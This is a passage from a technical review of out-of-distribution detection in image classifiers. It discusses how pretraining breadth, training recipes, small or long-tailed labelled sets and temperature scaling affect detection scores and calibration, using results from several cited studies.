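Some of the older datasets are closer to saturation than their published scores suggest, because they contain pictures of ImageNet-1k objects. Accepting such a picture is correct but counts as an error. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared eleven OOD datasets with small samples from which the NINCO researchers had removed these pictures by hand. EVA02-L's average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, and its FPR95 on Species fell from 40.2% to 15.1%.

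Fi-ImageNet-1k is far from saturated. DINOv3's 64.4% is the lowest FPR95 among the 30 classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The paper's abstract gives a lower bound of 51% because it includes models like CLIP that match pictures to text. One of them, SigLIP2, reached 51.2% using a list of names for things outside the 1,000 categories.

The method scores a picture by the share of its similarity that goes to the ImageNet-1k names rather than the extra names on the list, much as Fort and colleagues did with CLIP. Only the source of the extra names changes. The table gives FPR95 (%) for SigLIP2 and the average over eight such models.

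| Names added to the 1,000 categories | SigLIP2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (best score based on logits) | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| 5,000 words unlike any category | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the categories | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Both lists | 51.2 | 58.8 |
| The 522 correct names | 6.0 | 13.8 |

The language model GPT-5.4 suggested the close relatives, 20 for each category. The instructions gave the Dutch shepherd as an example of a close relative of the German shepherd. This list suits Fi-ImageNet-1k, where more than half the outliers are close relatives of the category they were mistaken for. Averaged over 13 other datasets, the 5,000 unrelated words worked better, with an FPR95 of 47.2% against 58.3% for the close relatives.

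The last row isn't a usable detector, since nobody knows the outliers' names in advance, but it shows that the pretrained features already separate most of these outliers from the 1,000 categories. SigLIP2 can match a picture to "tayra" when that name is an option, but without it the picture is usually accepted as an ImageNet-1k object. Pretraining can therefore produce features that distinguish a class, whether through exposure or breadth, without the detector using them to flag outliers. The detector has no information about which differences separate an outlier from the 1,000 categories.

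Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without using names. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD pictures to estimate how well any detector could do with those features. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, this classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect, and larger models narrowed the gap only slowly. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear classifier might do better.

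A larger share of the error came from features that were irrelevant to the outliers being detected. For four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in feature space raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. Finding those directions required access to the outliers, and the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist. Reiss and colleagues described the same problem for facial expressions. More pretraining can supply the missing features, but it doesn't determine which features the detector should use.

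### Accuracy and training recipe

Pretraining usually makes a classifier more accurate, and accuracy was higher in all seven pairs above, so higher accuracy might explain the better detection. Krumpl and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and detection without any pretraining on outside data. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained only on ImageNet-1k but with different training recipes, and averaged AUROC over 21 scores and eight OOD datasets.

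Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.08. Across all 56 networks, the correlation was close to zero (0.04). Most of the networks below the standard accuracy had been trained to resist adversarial images, which lowers accuracy, so the positive correlation in that range may partly reflect this training.

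Three of the networks illustrate the pattern. One, trained against strong adversarial changes, had an accuracy of 56.2% and an average AUROC of 74.5%. Another was trained the same way, but with the size of the changes set to zero, which amounts to ordinary training. It had an accuracy of 75.9% and an average AUROC of 88.9%. The third, trained with a modern recipe called TorchVision 2, had the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but an average AUROC of only 74.3%.

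The modern training recipes seem to harm detection by compressing the features. MixUp blends two training pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one picture into another, and TorchVision 2 combines both with further measures against overconfidence. When the largest logit was used to separate ImageNet-1k from iNaturalist, the FPR95 was 31% for the standard network, 58% for MixUp, 71% for CutMix and 78% for TorchVision 2. Krumpl and colleagues found that the features varied less under these recipes and the largest logits fell into a narrower range, so the largest logits for in-distribution and OOD pictures overlapped more.

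The damage also depends on the score. ReAct clips unusually high feature values before computing a score, and its FPR95 rose from 17% on the standard network to 89% on the TorchVision 2 network. Distance scores degraded less. Across the study, the particular combination of recipe and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the score alone.

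The same study makes it possible to estimate how much accuracy contributes directly. AUROC averages over all in-distribution pictures, so it can be split into the pictures that the network classifies correctly, a share $a$, and the rest:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC for telling correctly classified pictures from OOD pictures, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for misclassified ones. Krumpl and colleagues measured average values of 90.7% for $A_{\text{right}}$ and 67.7% for $A_{\text{wrong}}$ with MSP, and 89.1% and 84.0% with the nearest-neighbour score. With MSP, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is lower than $A_{\text{right}}$ because a network tends to give low confidence to the pictures it misclassifies. If both values stayed fixed, each additional point of accuracy would add 0.23 points to AUROC with MSP, but only 0.05 with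 the nearest-neighbour score.

In the seven pairs, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, which by this calculation should raise AUROC with MSP by about half a point. It actually rose by 4.3 points. This is only a rough comparison, because the averages used in the calculation come from other networks and mostly easier outliers. Whatever makes a network more accurate may also improve $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$. But fewer misclassified pictures can't be the main reason for the gain. The individual pairs support this, since ConvNeXt-B and the DeiT3-B for larger images had the same gain in accuracy but very different reductions in FPR95.

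The training recipe is harder to rule out. Without any outside data, changing the recipe moved average AUROC by more than 14 points, more than pretraining gained in any of the seven pairs. The two models in each pair share an architecture, but the ImageNet-21k version also had an extra stage of training, and other settings may differ. In the 54-model analysis, the recipe changes along with the architecture and the data. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) likewise change the architecture and the pretraining together, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

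Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. That makes it unlikely that the transformer architecture alone produced the large gains Fort and colleagues reported on CIFAR-100, although transformers could still benefit more from pretraining than ResNets do.

### The experiment that is still missing

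The results suggest that the gain comes mainly from breadth, particularly from training on many labelled categories. Exposure probably inflates the gain on some datasets, and accuracy contributes little directly. However, none of the studies varies exposure alone. The 2019 experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest, but it removed classes related to the target classes from pretraining, rather than classes related to the outliers.

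A suitable experiment would use one architecture, one training recipe and the same target labels. Researchers would randomly split the ImageNet-21k categories outside ImageNet-1k into two halves, A and B. They would pretrain one backbone on ImageNet-21k without A and another on ImageNet-21k without B, fine-tune both on ImageNet-1k, and test both on new pictures from each half. Every outlier class would then be in the pretraining data of one backbone but not the other, so differences in difficulty between classes would cancel out.

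Let $R(g,h)$ be the AUROC on outliers from half $h$ for the backbone pretrained without half $g$. The effect of exposure is the average advantage on classes that the backbone has met:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(B,A) - R(A,A) + R(A,B) - R(B,B)\big]$$

The effect of broader data is the improvement on classes that it has not met, compared with a network trained only on ImageNet-1k, whose average AUROC on the two halves is $R_0$:

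$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(A,A) + R(B,B)\big] - R_0$$

If the network without pretraining reached 80%, and the pretrained networks reached 84% on unexposed classes and 86% on exposed ones, breadth would account for four points and exposure for two more. To keep differences in accuracy and training length from affecting $G$, the network without pretraining would need the same total number of training steps as the pretrained ones, and the researchers could stop fine-tuning the pretrained ones early, when they match its accuracy.

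A random split would leave close relatives of most outliers in the pretraining data. The data might contain no tayras, for example, but would still include weasels, otters and badgers. A second version should therefore remove whole branches of the category tree, such as all musical instruments, to measure how much broad pretraining helps when the data includes no close relatives of the outliers. Researchers should also repeat both versions with self-supervised pretraining on the same images, because exposure without labels seemed to make outliers harder to detect.

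## How detection changes as the labelled set shrinks

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on at least 50,000 labelled images, but a hospital or a factory may have only 500. With so few, detection can get worse for three reasons. The classifier may memorise its training images and become confident about almost everything. The backbone may not learn features that separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. And the detector may have too few images to estimate the class means, covariance matrix or other quantities in its score.

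Pretraining should help with overconfidence and poor features, because the backbone has already learned from many other images. But the detector still has to estimate the means and the covariance from the target data, and pretraining can make this harder, because large pretrained networks often produce feature vectors with more dimensions.

A developer who lacks labels may still have plenty of images. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* compares features learned from the same images with and without labels. When the detectors trained on outliers from the test dataset, labels raised AUROC by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD test, but by only 0.02 points on house numbers. When they trained on other outliers, labels added 12.3 points on CIFAR-10. Missing labels therefore seem to matter mainly for near-OOD inputs, as long as the images are available.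 Most of the experiments below remove both images and labels.

### Estimating a covariance from 500 images

Suppose a developer has 500 images, 50 in each of ten classes, and a backbone with 512 features. To estimate the shared covariance $\Sigma$, the class-wise Mahalanobis score subtracts the class mean from each image's features. The 50 deviations in a class add up to zero, so the last one follows from the other 49. Ten classes therefore supply at most 490 independent deviations:

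$$\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma) \le N - C = 500 - 10 = 490 < 512$$

The training images do not vary in at least 22 directions of feature space, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ does not exist and computing the score would require dividing by zero. The large DINOv3 model, with its 1,024 features, would have at least 534 such directions.

A larger dataset can make the matrix invertible without making it accurate. Suppose the features are normally distributed and their true variance is 1 in every direction. With 1,000 images, the estimated variances would range from about 0.08 to 3.0, according to a standard result on random matrices (the Marchenko–Pastur law). The score would then weight some directions 37 times as heavily as others by chance. The range narrows to 0.46–1.74 with 5,000 images and 0.81–1.21 with 50,000.

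The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to the covariance matrix, as Barkley and colleagues do in their label-free score. In a direction without measured variation, a displacement of 0.5 then adds $0.25/\lambda$ to the squared distance. That is 25 if $\lambda = 0.01$ but only 0.25 if $\lambda = 1$, so $\lambda$ can largely determine the ranking. A developer without OOD examples can choose the value that makes held-out familiar images most probable under the fitted distribution. An alternative to regularisation is to ignore correlations and estimate only the 512 variances, instead of the 131,328 distinct numbers in the full matrix.

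Nearest-neighbour scores don't require a covariance estimate. Sun and colleagues searched a random 1% of the ImageNet training set, about 13 images per class, and reduced $k$ in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. Detection was about as good as with the full set. But the backbone had learned from all 1.28 million images, so this shows only that the search needs few reference images.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

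If some scores need more data than others, the best choice should depend on the size of the training set. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested this on 16 pairs of familiar and OOD datasets. They trained a ResNet-34 from random weights on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or images of house numbers, using either all the training images or 10% of them.

One of their comparisons was between the Mahalanobis score and ODIN, which divides the logits by a large temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. (ODIN can also nudge each input towards higher confidence, but this step needs OOD examples for tuning, so they left it out of the main comparison.) They used $T = 1{,}000$, at which the softmax is almost linear:

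$$\max_c\, p(c \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

Here $\bar z$ is the mean logit, so ODIN in effect ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the mean.

The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with all the training data, but on only three with 10% of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of estimating the covariance.

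The number of wins is a poor measure of how large the differences are, so the table shows AUROC (%) averaged over the OOD datasets for each familiar dataset. Each cell gives the result with all the training data, then with 10% of it.

| Familiar data | Test accuracy | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8 → 82.2 | 87.8 → 73.9 | 86.7 → 74.4 | 89.8 → 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.3 → 37.4 | 80.4 → 62.0 | 81.5 → 62.5 | 82.3 → 59.1 |
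| House numbers | 96.1 → 92.0 | 95.5 → 92.6 | 95.9 → 93.5 | 96.3 → 92.6 |

Across all 16 pairs, ODIN averaged 77.8% with the reduced data and the Mahalanobis score averaged 77.6%. Both averages were more than ten points lower than with the full data, a much larger difference than the one between the two methods. The Mahalanobis score did worse than ODIN on 13 pairs, six of them on house numbers, where it trailed by 1.2 points or less. On CIFAR-10 it still had the higher average, because it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 55.5% for ODIN.

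The covariance may not be the whole explanation either. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, and both reduced CIFAR datasets have 5,000 images, enough to make the covariance matrix invertible. Yet the Mahalanobis score held up much better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, where it was close to chance on four of the five OOD datasets. Overfitting could have contributed. If a network fits its training images closely but classifies only 37% of new ones correctly, the training features probably form much tighter clusters than the features of new images from the same classes. The estimated variances would then be too small, and new pictures of rockets would be scored as unfamiliar along with the airplanes.

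Tajwar and colleagues also propose a score without a covariance, called POD, which averages the squared distance to 20 training images of each class and takes the smallest average. With $m_c$ as the mean feature vector of the $M = 20$ images $x_{cj}$ from class $c$, this average splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \lVert f(x) - f(x_{cj}) \rVert^2 = \lVert f(x) - m_c \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \lVert f(x_{cj}) - m_c \rVert^2$$

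The detector therefore has to estimate only a mean and one measure of spread for each class. With the reduced data, POD beat the Mahalanobis score on ten of the 16 pairs, up from four with all the data. Its average of 78.4% was again only slightly better than the others.

Lee and colleagues had reported the opposite pattern, with the Mahalanobis score staying strong on small CIFAR-10 training sets while MSP and ODIN deteriorated. The Mahalanobis score also had the best average on CIFAR-10 in the later study, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues' full method also combines distances from several layers, and the early layers of a ResNet have fewer features, which makes their covariances easier to estimate.

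Settings chosen on a large dataset may not suit a small one. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, Tajwar and colleagues raised ODIN's AUROC against house numbers from 55.5% to 93.5% by tuning its input nudges on the OOD test data. But with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the best nudge size for the full training set worked very poorly with the reduced one, and vice versa.

### Bayesian networks and 500 digits

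Many sets of weights can fit 500 images about equally well, and ordinary training finds one of them. A Bayesian neural network instead learns a probability distribution over the weights. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible different weights are before training, and updates it using the data. To classify an input, it averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the resulting distribution.

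Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared the two approaches on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, without pretraining on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 digits. For the Bayesian version they drew $S = 500$ networks with weights $w_s$ and computed the predictive entropy:

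$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(c \mid x, w_s), \qquad H(x) = -\sum_c \bar p(c \mid x)\,\log \bar p(c \mid x)$$

For a single ordinary network, the same formula gives the softmax entropy. In both cases, high entropy suggests an OOD input. Suppose one network gives 99% to the digit 3 and another gives 99% to the digit 8. Each has an entropy of only 0.06, but their average is split evenly between the two digits and has an entropy of 0.69. Mutual information, another of the tested scores, is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks. Here it is about 0.64, so almost all of the predictive entropy comes from disagreement between the networks.

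The expected logits are the averages of the networks' logits. If the logits for the digits 3 and 8 are (8, 0) in one network and (0, 8) in the other, the expected logits are (4, 4), so disagreement halves the largest logit. The networks mostly agree on a familiar digit, so the largest logit stays high.

The OOD data were pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST), characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and letters in various fonts (notMNIST). The table gives the average AUROC (%) over the four datasets.

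| Network and score | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax entropy | 46.8 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary, largest logit | 41.4 | 50.4 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary, nearest neighbour | 86.0 | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| Bayesian, predictive entropy | 85.8 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Bayesian, largest expected logit | 89.2 | 93.5 | 96.4 |
| Bayesian, nearest neighbour | 84.6 | 86.5 | 92.5 |

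With 500 digits, the ordinary network's softmax entropy was close to chance on clothes (52%) and letters (54%), somewhat better on Japanese characters (66%), and far below chance on Omniglot (15%). The Bayesian network's predictive entropy reached 83% on clothes, 86% on letters, 75% on Japanese characters and 99% on Omniglot.

The ordinary network's nearest-neighbour score averaged 86.0%, as good as the Bayesian predictive entropy. Its outputs therefore contained enough information to detect most of the outliers, and the main failure was overconfidence rather than poor features. Raina and Schmah measured distances between logit vectors, which have only ten numbers, one for each digit, so this score also avoids estimating statistics in hundreds of dimensions.

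Of the scores tested on digits, the best was a modified nearest-neighbour distance. It is the distance to the closest class minus the average distance to the other classes, so an input roughly equally far from every class looks unfamiliar. With 500 digits, it averaged 90.4% using expected logits, against 84.9% using the ordinary network's logits.

The ordinary network may have been a weak baseline. Trained on 500 digits, it classified 84.2% of test images correctly, compared with 92.6% for the Bayesian network trained on the same data. Raina and Schmah tuned the Bayesian network's prior, and stronger regularisation might have helped the ordinary network too. But accuracy can't explain the whole gap in detection, because with 5,000 digits the two networks' accuracies were within one point of each other and predictive entropy still beat softmax entropy by 16 points.

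These results show that detection can work with 500 labels and no outside data, at least for simple images. Raina and Schmah's second experiment, with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, does not show the same for photographs, because the ordinary ResNet-18 started from ImageNet weights and the Bayesian version had a prior centred on them. The Bayesian advantage was also much smaller, with predictive entropy averaging 91.2% and softmax entropy 90.5%. Pretraining may already have prevented most of the overconfidence that Bayesian averaging corrected on digits, although the images and the architecture also differed.

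### Pretrained and from-scratch networks on the same data

Raina and Schmah's ordinary pretrained CIFAR-10 network and the one Tajwar and colleagues trained from scratch both learned from 500 images per class. The pretrained network detected house numbers with an AUROC of 90.8%, against 60.5% for the network trained from scratch. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the AUROCs were 82.7% and 77.8%. The comparison is rough because the networks have different depths and their scores, softmax entropy and MSP, are similar but not identical.

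In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on five specialised datasets, both from random weights and by fine-tuning ImageNet weights. For each dataset, they used the other four as OOD data. Fine-tuning improved detection for every dataset and every score. The table shows classification accuracy (%), which helps explain where the networks trained from scratch did poorly.

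| Familiar data | Total images | Images per class | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant seedlings | 5,544 | 462 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
| Food | 101,000 | 1,000 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| Dog breeds | 10,222 | 85 | 26.7 | 79.4 |
| Car models | 16,185 | 83 | 18.2 | 77.6 |
| Bird species | 11,788 | 59 | 24.7 | 71.9 |

The smallest dataset was the easiest for networks trained from scratch, because it had only 12 classes and hundreds of images of each. On dogs, cars and birds, these networks barely learned the classes, and their OOD detection tended to be poor too. The number of images per class and the difficulty of telling the classes apart seem to be more useful for predicting OOD detection performance than the total size of the dataset.

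Techapanurak and Okatani also tested OOD classes of the same kind as the familiar ones. With 20 dog breeds as familiar data and five others as OOD, pretraining raised AUROC with MSP from 61.1% to 88.7%. The gain was much smaller with 46 kinds of food as familiar data and 47 others as OOD, from 82.5% to 84.6%. The food classifier had 800 training images per class, so this is consistent with pretraining mattering less when data is plentiful. But ImageNet contains 118 dog breeds, including some of those in the test, whereas the researchers had removed the eight food classes that occur in ImageNet. Seeing some of the test breeds during pretraining could therefore explain part of the larger gain on dogs.

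Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, tested detectors that use no class labels on progressively smaller training sets. They treated one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the rest as anomalies. Their detector measures an image's distance to the two nearest training images in the feature space of a frozen ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. It remained accurate with only ten training images, while a network trained from scratch to recognise geometric changes to images lost accuracy quickly as the training set shrank.

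They also compared the frozen detector with a stronger self-supervised method, MHRot, which predicts the rotation and shift applied to a picture. The table gives AUROC (%).

| Normal class | Training images | Frozen features | MHRot, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of flower | 10 | 93.9 | 65.9 |
| One bird species | about 30 | 95.2 | 64.4 |
| One type of white blood cell | a few tens | 82.9 | 60.5 |
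| One CIFAR-10 class | 5,000 | 92.5 | 90.1 |
| Cats or dogs | 10,000 | 97.5 | 88.5 |

The gap is widest where there is the least data, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Blood cells, for instance, have no natural orientation, which puts a method based on rotation at a disadvantage. Ten images are probably enough for the frozen detector because the feature vectors of a single class lie close together. Replacing all 5,000 stored vectors of a CIFAR-10 class with their mean lowered AUROC only from 92.5% to 91.9%. However, when nine CIFAR-10 classes were treated together as normal, the detector reached 71.7% even with all the data.

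*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* estimates how much target data can replace pretraining. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues trained diffusion models on growing sets of normal blood-cell images and compared them with one pretrained on about 90,000 tissue images. The blood-cell models approached the pretrained model's performance when trained on around 10,000 images. That figure applies only to pretraining on related medical images, since their model pretrained on ImageNet was much weaker.

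No one seems to have run the equivalent experiment for classifiers, which would mean training the same network from random and from pretrained weights on the same shrinking labelled set, and measuring OOD detection at each size with several scores. Similar studies measure something else. For example, *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning* (2026) reduces a dataset on retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease, to 1% of its size, or fewer than 100 images. Pretraining helped most at that size, but the study's AUROC measures how well the network recognises the disease, not how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

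Bundele and colleagues also report accuracy for ImageNet and random starting weights with 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels. Accuracy generally rose more between 1% and 10% than between 10% and 100%. Detection may not follow the same curve, because in their detection tests the better starting weights depended on the self-supervised method. Starting from ImageNet weights rather than random ones made DINO much better at detection but made VICReg worse.

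### A handful of images per class

Few-shot detectors learn from as few as one labelled image of each familiar class. (In the few-shot outlier exposure of Fort and colleagues, the few examples are outliers instead.) Most few-shot detectors build on CLIP. A common approach, CoOp, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns only a few vectors that replace the words around each class name, so far fewer parameters can overfit than when a whole network is trained.

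*LoCoOp* extends CoOp by making its own outliers. According to *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), it uses CLIP to find patches in the familiar images that can serve as outliers, whereas other methods use random crops. Training then pushes the predictions for these patches towards an even spread across the classes, much like outlier exposure but without outside images. For example, training on a patch of sky from a photograph of a rocket would discourage the classifier from treating sky as evidence of a rocket.

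The gap between these methods can stay small even with more images. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its method improved detection on SUN by 0.27% with one image per class and by 1.12% with eight. These studies mostly compare ways of adapting the same kind of pretrained model, so they don't show how a network trained from scratch would do with so few images.

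### Long-tailed data

A dataset can also be large overall but have very few images of some classes. CIFAR100-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, has 500 images of its most common class and five of its rarest.

Such imbalance can mislead a distance score even when the covariance is accurate. Suppose the features of each class are normally distributed and the detector knows their true covariance, but has to estimate the mean of class $c$ from $N_c$ images. For a new image of that class, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance to the estimated mean is

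$$\mathbb{E}\big[D^2\big] = d\left(1 + \frac{1}{N_c}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of features. With 512 features, this is about 513 for a class of 500 images and 614 for a class of five. The usual standard deviation of the squared distance is only about 32, so nearly every new image of the rare class would look unusually far from its own class mean.

Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared networks trained from scratch with pretrained ones on three long-tailed datasets. All the networks were trained with outlier exposure, so even the from-scratch ones used images from large general collections. The table gives AUROC (%).

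| Network and score | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, MSP | 89.8 | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned, MSP | 94.1 | 79.0 | 72.3 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 92.9 | 74.9 | 68.9 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | 90.2 | 72.6 | 70.7 |

With MSP, pretraining added four to six points. On CIFAR100-LT, however, the entire gain disappeared with the nearest-neighbour score, as one would expect if that method gives new images of rare classes scores typical of out-of-distribution images. The ImageNet-LT result needs some caution because the pretrained network, a DINO model, had been trained on ImageNet. Its training data therefore probably included many more images of the rare classes than ImageNet-LT contains, though without their labels.

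The pretrained features also needed some adaptation. On CIFAR100-LT, a classifier using the unadapted features reached 72.2%, slightly below the network trained from scratch. Retuning only the backbone's normalisation layers on the target task's training images raised this to 78.0%. These layers rescale the activations, and their original settings reflected the pretraining images.

Udayangani and colleagues also ran some of the detectors on the balanced datasets, which shows whether the pretraining advantage grows as data becomes scarcer. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained nearest-neighbour detector was 1.6 points ahead of the from-scratch network with MSP on balanced data, but 0.3 behind on long-tailed data. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.9 points behind on balanced data and 0.4 ahead on long-tailed data. The advantage did not grow consistently, although the two networks used different scores, and long-tailed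 data may be particularly hard for the nearest-neighbour score.

The paper's own method links each image to similar ones in a graph and combines the features of neighbours, so that rare classes can use information from similar images. Its AUROC on CIFAR100-LT was 85.1% when it scored all the test images together, but fell to 69.2% in batches of 512, below the network trained from scratch. The method therefore suits large archives better than a system that has to score each input as it arrives.

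They also repeated their CIFAR10-LT experiment after removing 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done in 2019. AUROC fell from 97.4% to 96.6%, and accuracy on the rarer half of the classes fell from 88.8% to 86.6%. Most of the benefit for rare classes therefore did not depend on those classes appearing in the pretraining data.

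## Which approach gives better-calibrated confidence

Networks trained from scratch on small labelled datasets tend to be overconfident, and pretraining seems to reduce this. That can improve calibration without improving detection of unfamiliar inputs, because calibration depends on the values of the probabilities, while AUROC, a common measure of detection, depends only on their order.

### Two classifiers with opposite faults

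Suppose two classifiers each receive 100 familiar pictures and 100 airplanes, which are OOD. Both classify 80 of the familiar pictures correctly.

| | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, airplanes | Calibration error, familiar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Classifier B | 99% | 98% | 19% | 100% |

Classifier A is perfectly calibrated on familiar pictures, but it can't detect unfamiliar ones because it gives every picture the same score, and no rescaling can change that. Classifier B is badly overconfident but separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures perfectly. A developer could correct B's confidence by replacing 99% with 80% and 98% with 20%, and its AUROC would stay at 100% because the order of the scores wouldn't change.

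A's calibration also fails when the pictures include airplanes. If 100 of 1,000 pictures are airplanes, A still assigns 80% confidence to every answer but gets only 720 right. Its answers for the airplanes are all wrong, so its confidence in them should be zero. Softmax can't produce that result because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, its probabilities only compare the known classes with each other.

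Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, found a milder version of this split. They trained classifiers with the same ImageNet-pretrained backbone, using either the ordinary loss or an "evidential" one, which makes the network output an amount of evidence for each class. After they corrected every network's confidence on held-out images, the calibration error was 2.5% to 3.1% with the ordinary loss and 3.9% to 4.4% with the evidential one. But the evidential networks were better at detecting fetal scans, which were OOD, with an AUROC of about 96% against 94% to 95%. On a second dataset, the ordinary loss again gave better calibration, and detection was about equal.

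### The 2019 calibration results

Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on the networks from their detection experiments, which they had either trained from scratch or pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned. Their main measure was the root-mean-square (RMS) error between the confidence $C$ and the accuracy at that confidence:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\Big[\big(P(\hat Y = Y \mid C) - C\big)^2\Big]}$$

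RMS error squares the gaps, so it gives large ones more weight than mean absolute error does. If half the predictions have no gap and half have a gap of ten points, the mean absolute error is 5 points and the RMS error is 7.1 points.

| Calibration error (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS, from scratch | 6.4 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| RMS, pretrained | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Mean absolute, from scratch | 2.9 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
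| Mean absolute, pretrained | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Pretraining at least halved the RMS calibration error on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 it cut the error by almost three quarters, but the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images stayed at about 75%. The pretrained network's confidence was therefore much better calibrated, but no better at distinguishing familiar objects from new ones in similar photographs.

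The improvement doesn't seem to require pretraining on the target classes. The error halved on Tiny ImageNet even though the researchers had removed its classes from the pretraining data. For CIFAR-10, pretraining on Places365, a dataset of scene images, gave an RMS error of 3.1%, almost as low as the 2.9% with ImageNet.

Some of the improvement may come from shorter training on the target data. The pretrained networks made ten passes through the CIFAR images, against 100 for those trained from scratch, so they had less time to become overconfident. Needing fewer passes is still a practical benefit of pretraining, because a network trained from scratch would probably be much less accurate after ten. But the difference in training length could mean that the main fault of the from-scratch networks was overconfidence, which a developer can correct after training.

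### Temperature scaling

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{i \in \text{held-out}} \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The developer chooses the temperature that makes the correct labels of held-out images most probable. In the earlier example, with 99 logits at 0 and a rocket logit of 8, the network gives rocket a probability of 97%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.6 reduces rocket's logit to 5 and its probability to 60%. Rocket remains the top category, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues found this simple method surprisingly effective at calibration on most datasets.

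With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) points out that it preserves the order of the logits for one input but not necessarily the order of the top probabilities across inputs. For example, two pictures with logits (1, 0, 0) and (4, 3.8, 0) have top probabilities of 57.6% and 54.4% at $T=1$, but 41.1% and 45.5% at $T=3$. The effect is usually small. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks but barely changed how well their confidence separated correct from incorrect answers.

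*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which uses this reordering to improve detection. ODIN needs a very different temperature from the one that gives good calibration. At $T = 1{,}000$, the rocket picture's top probability is 1.01%, so a CIFAR-100 classifier would assign about 1% confidence to answers that are mostly right.

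### What tuning costs when labels are few

Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) show that pretraining improves calibration when no temperature scaling is used, but not that it beats training from scratch with a tuned temperature, for which they report no figure. They report temperature scaling only on top of pretraining, where it lowered the RMS calibration error on Tiny ImageNet from 4.15% to 3.55%.

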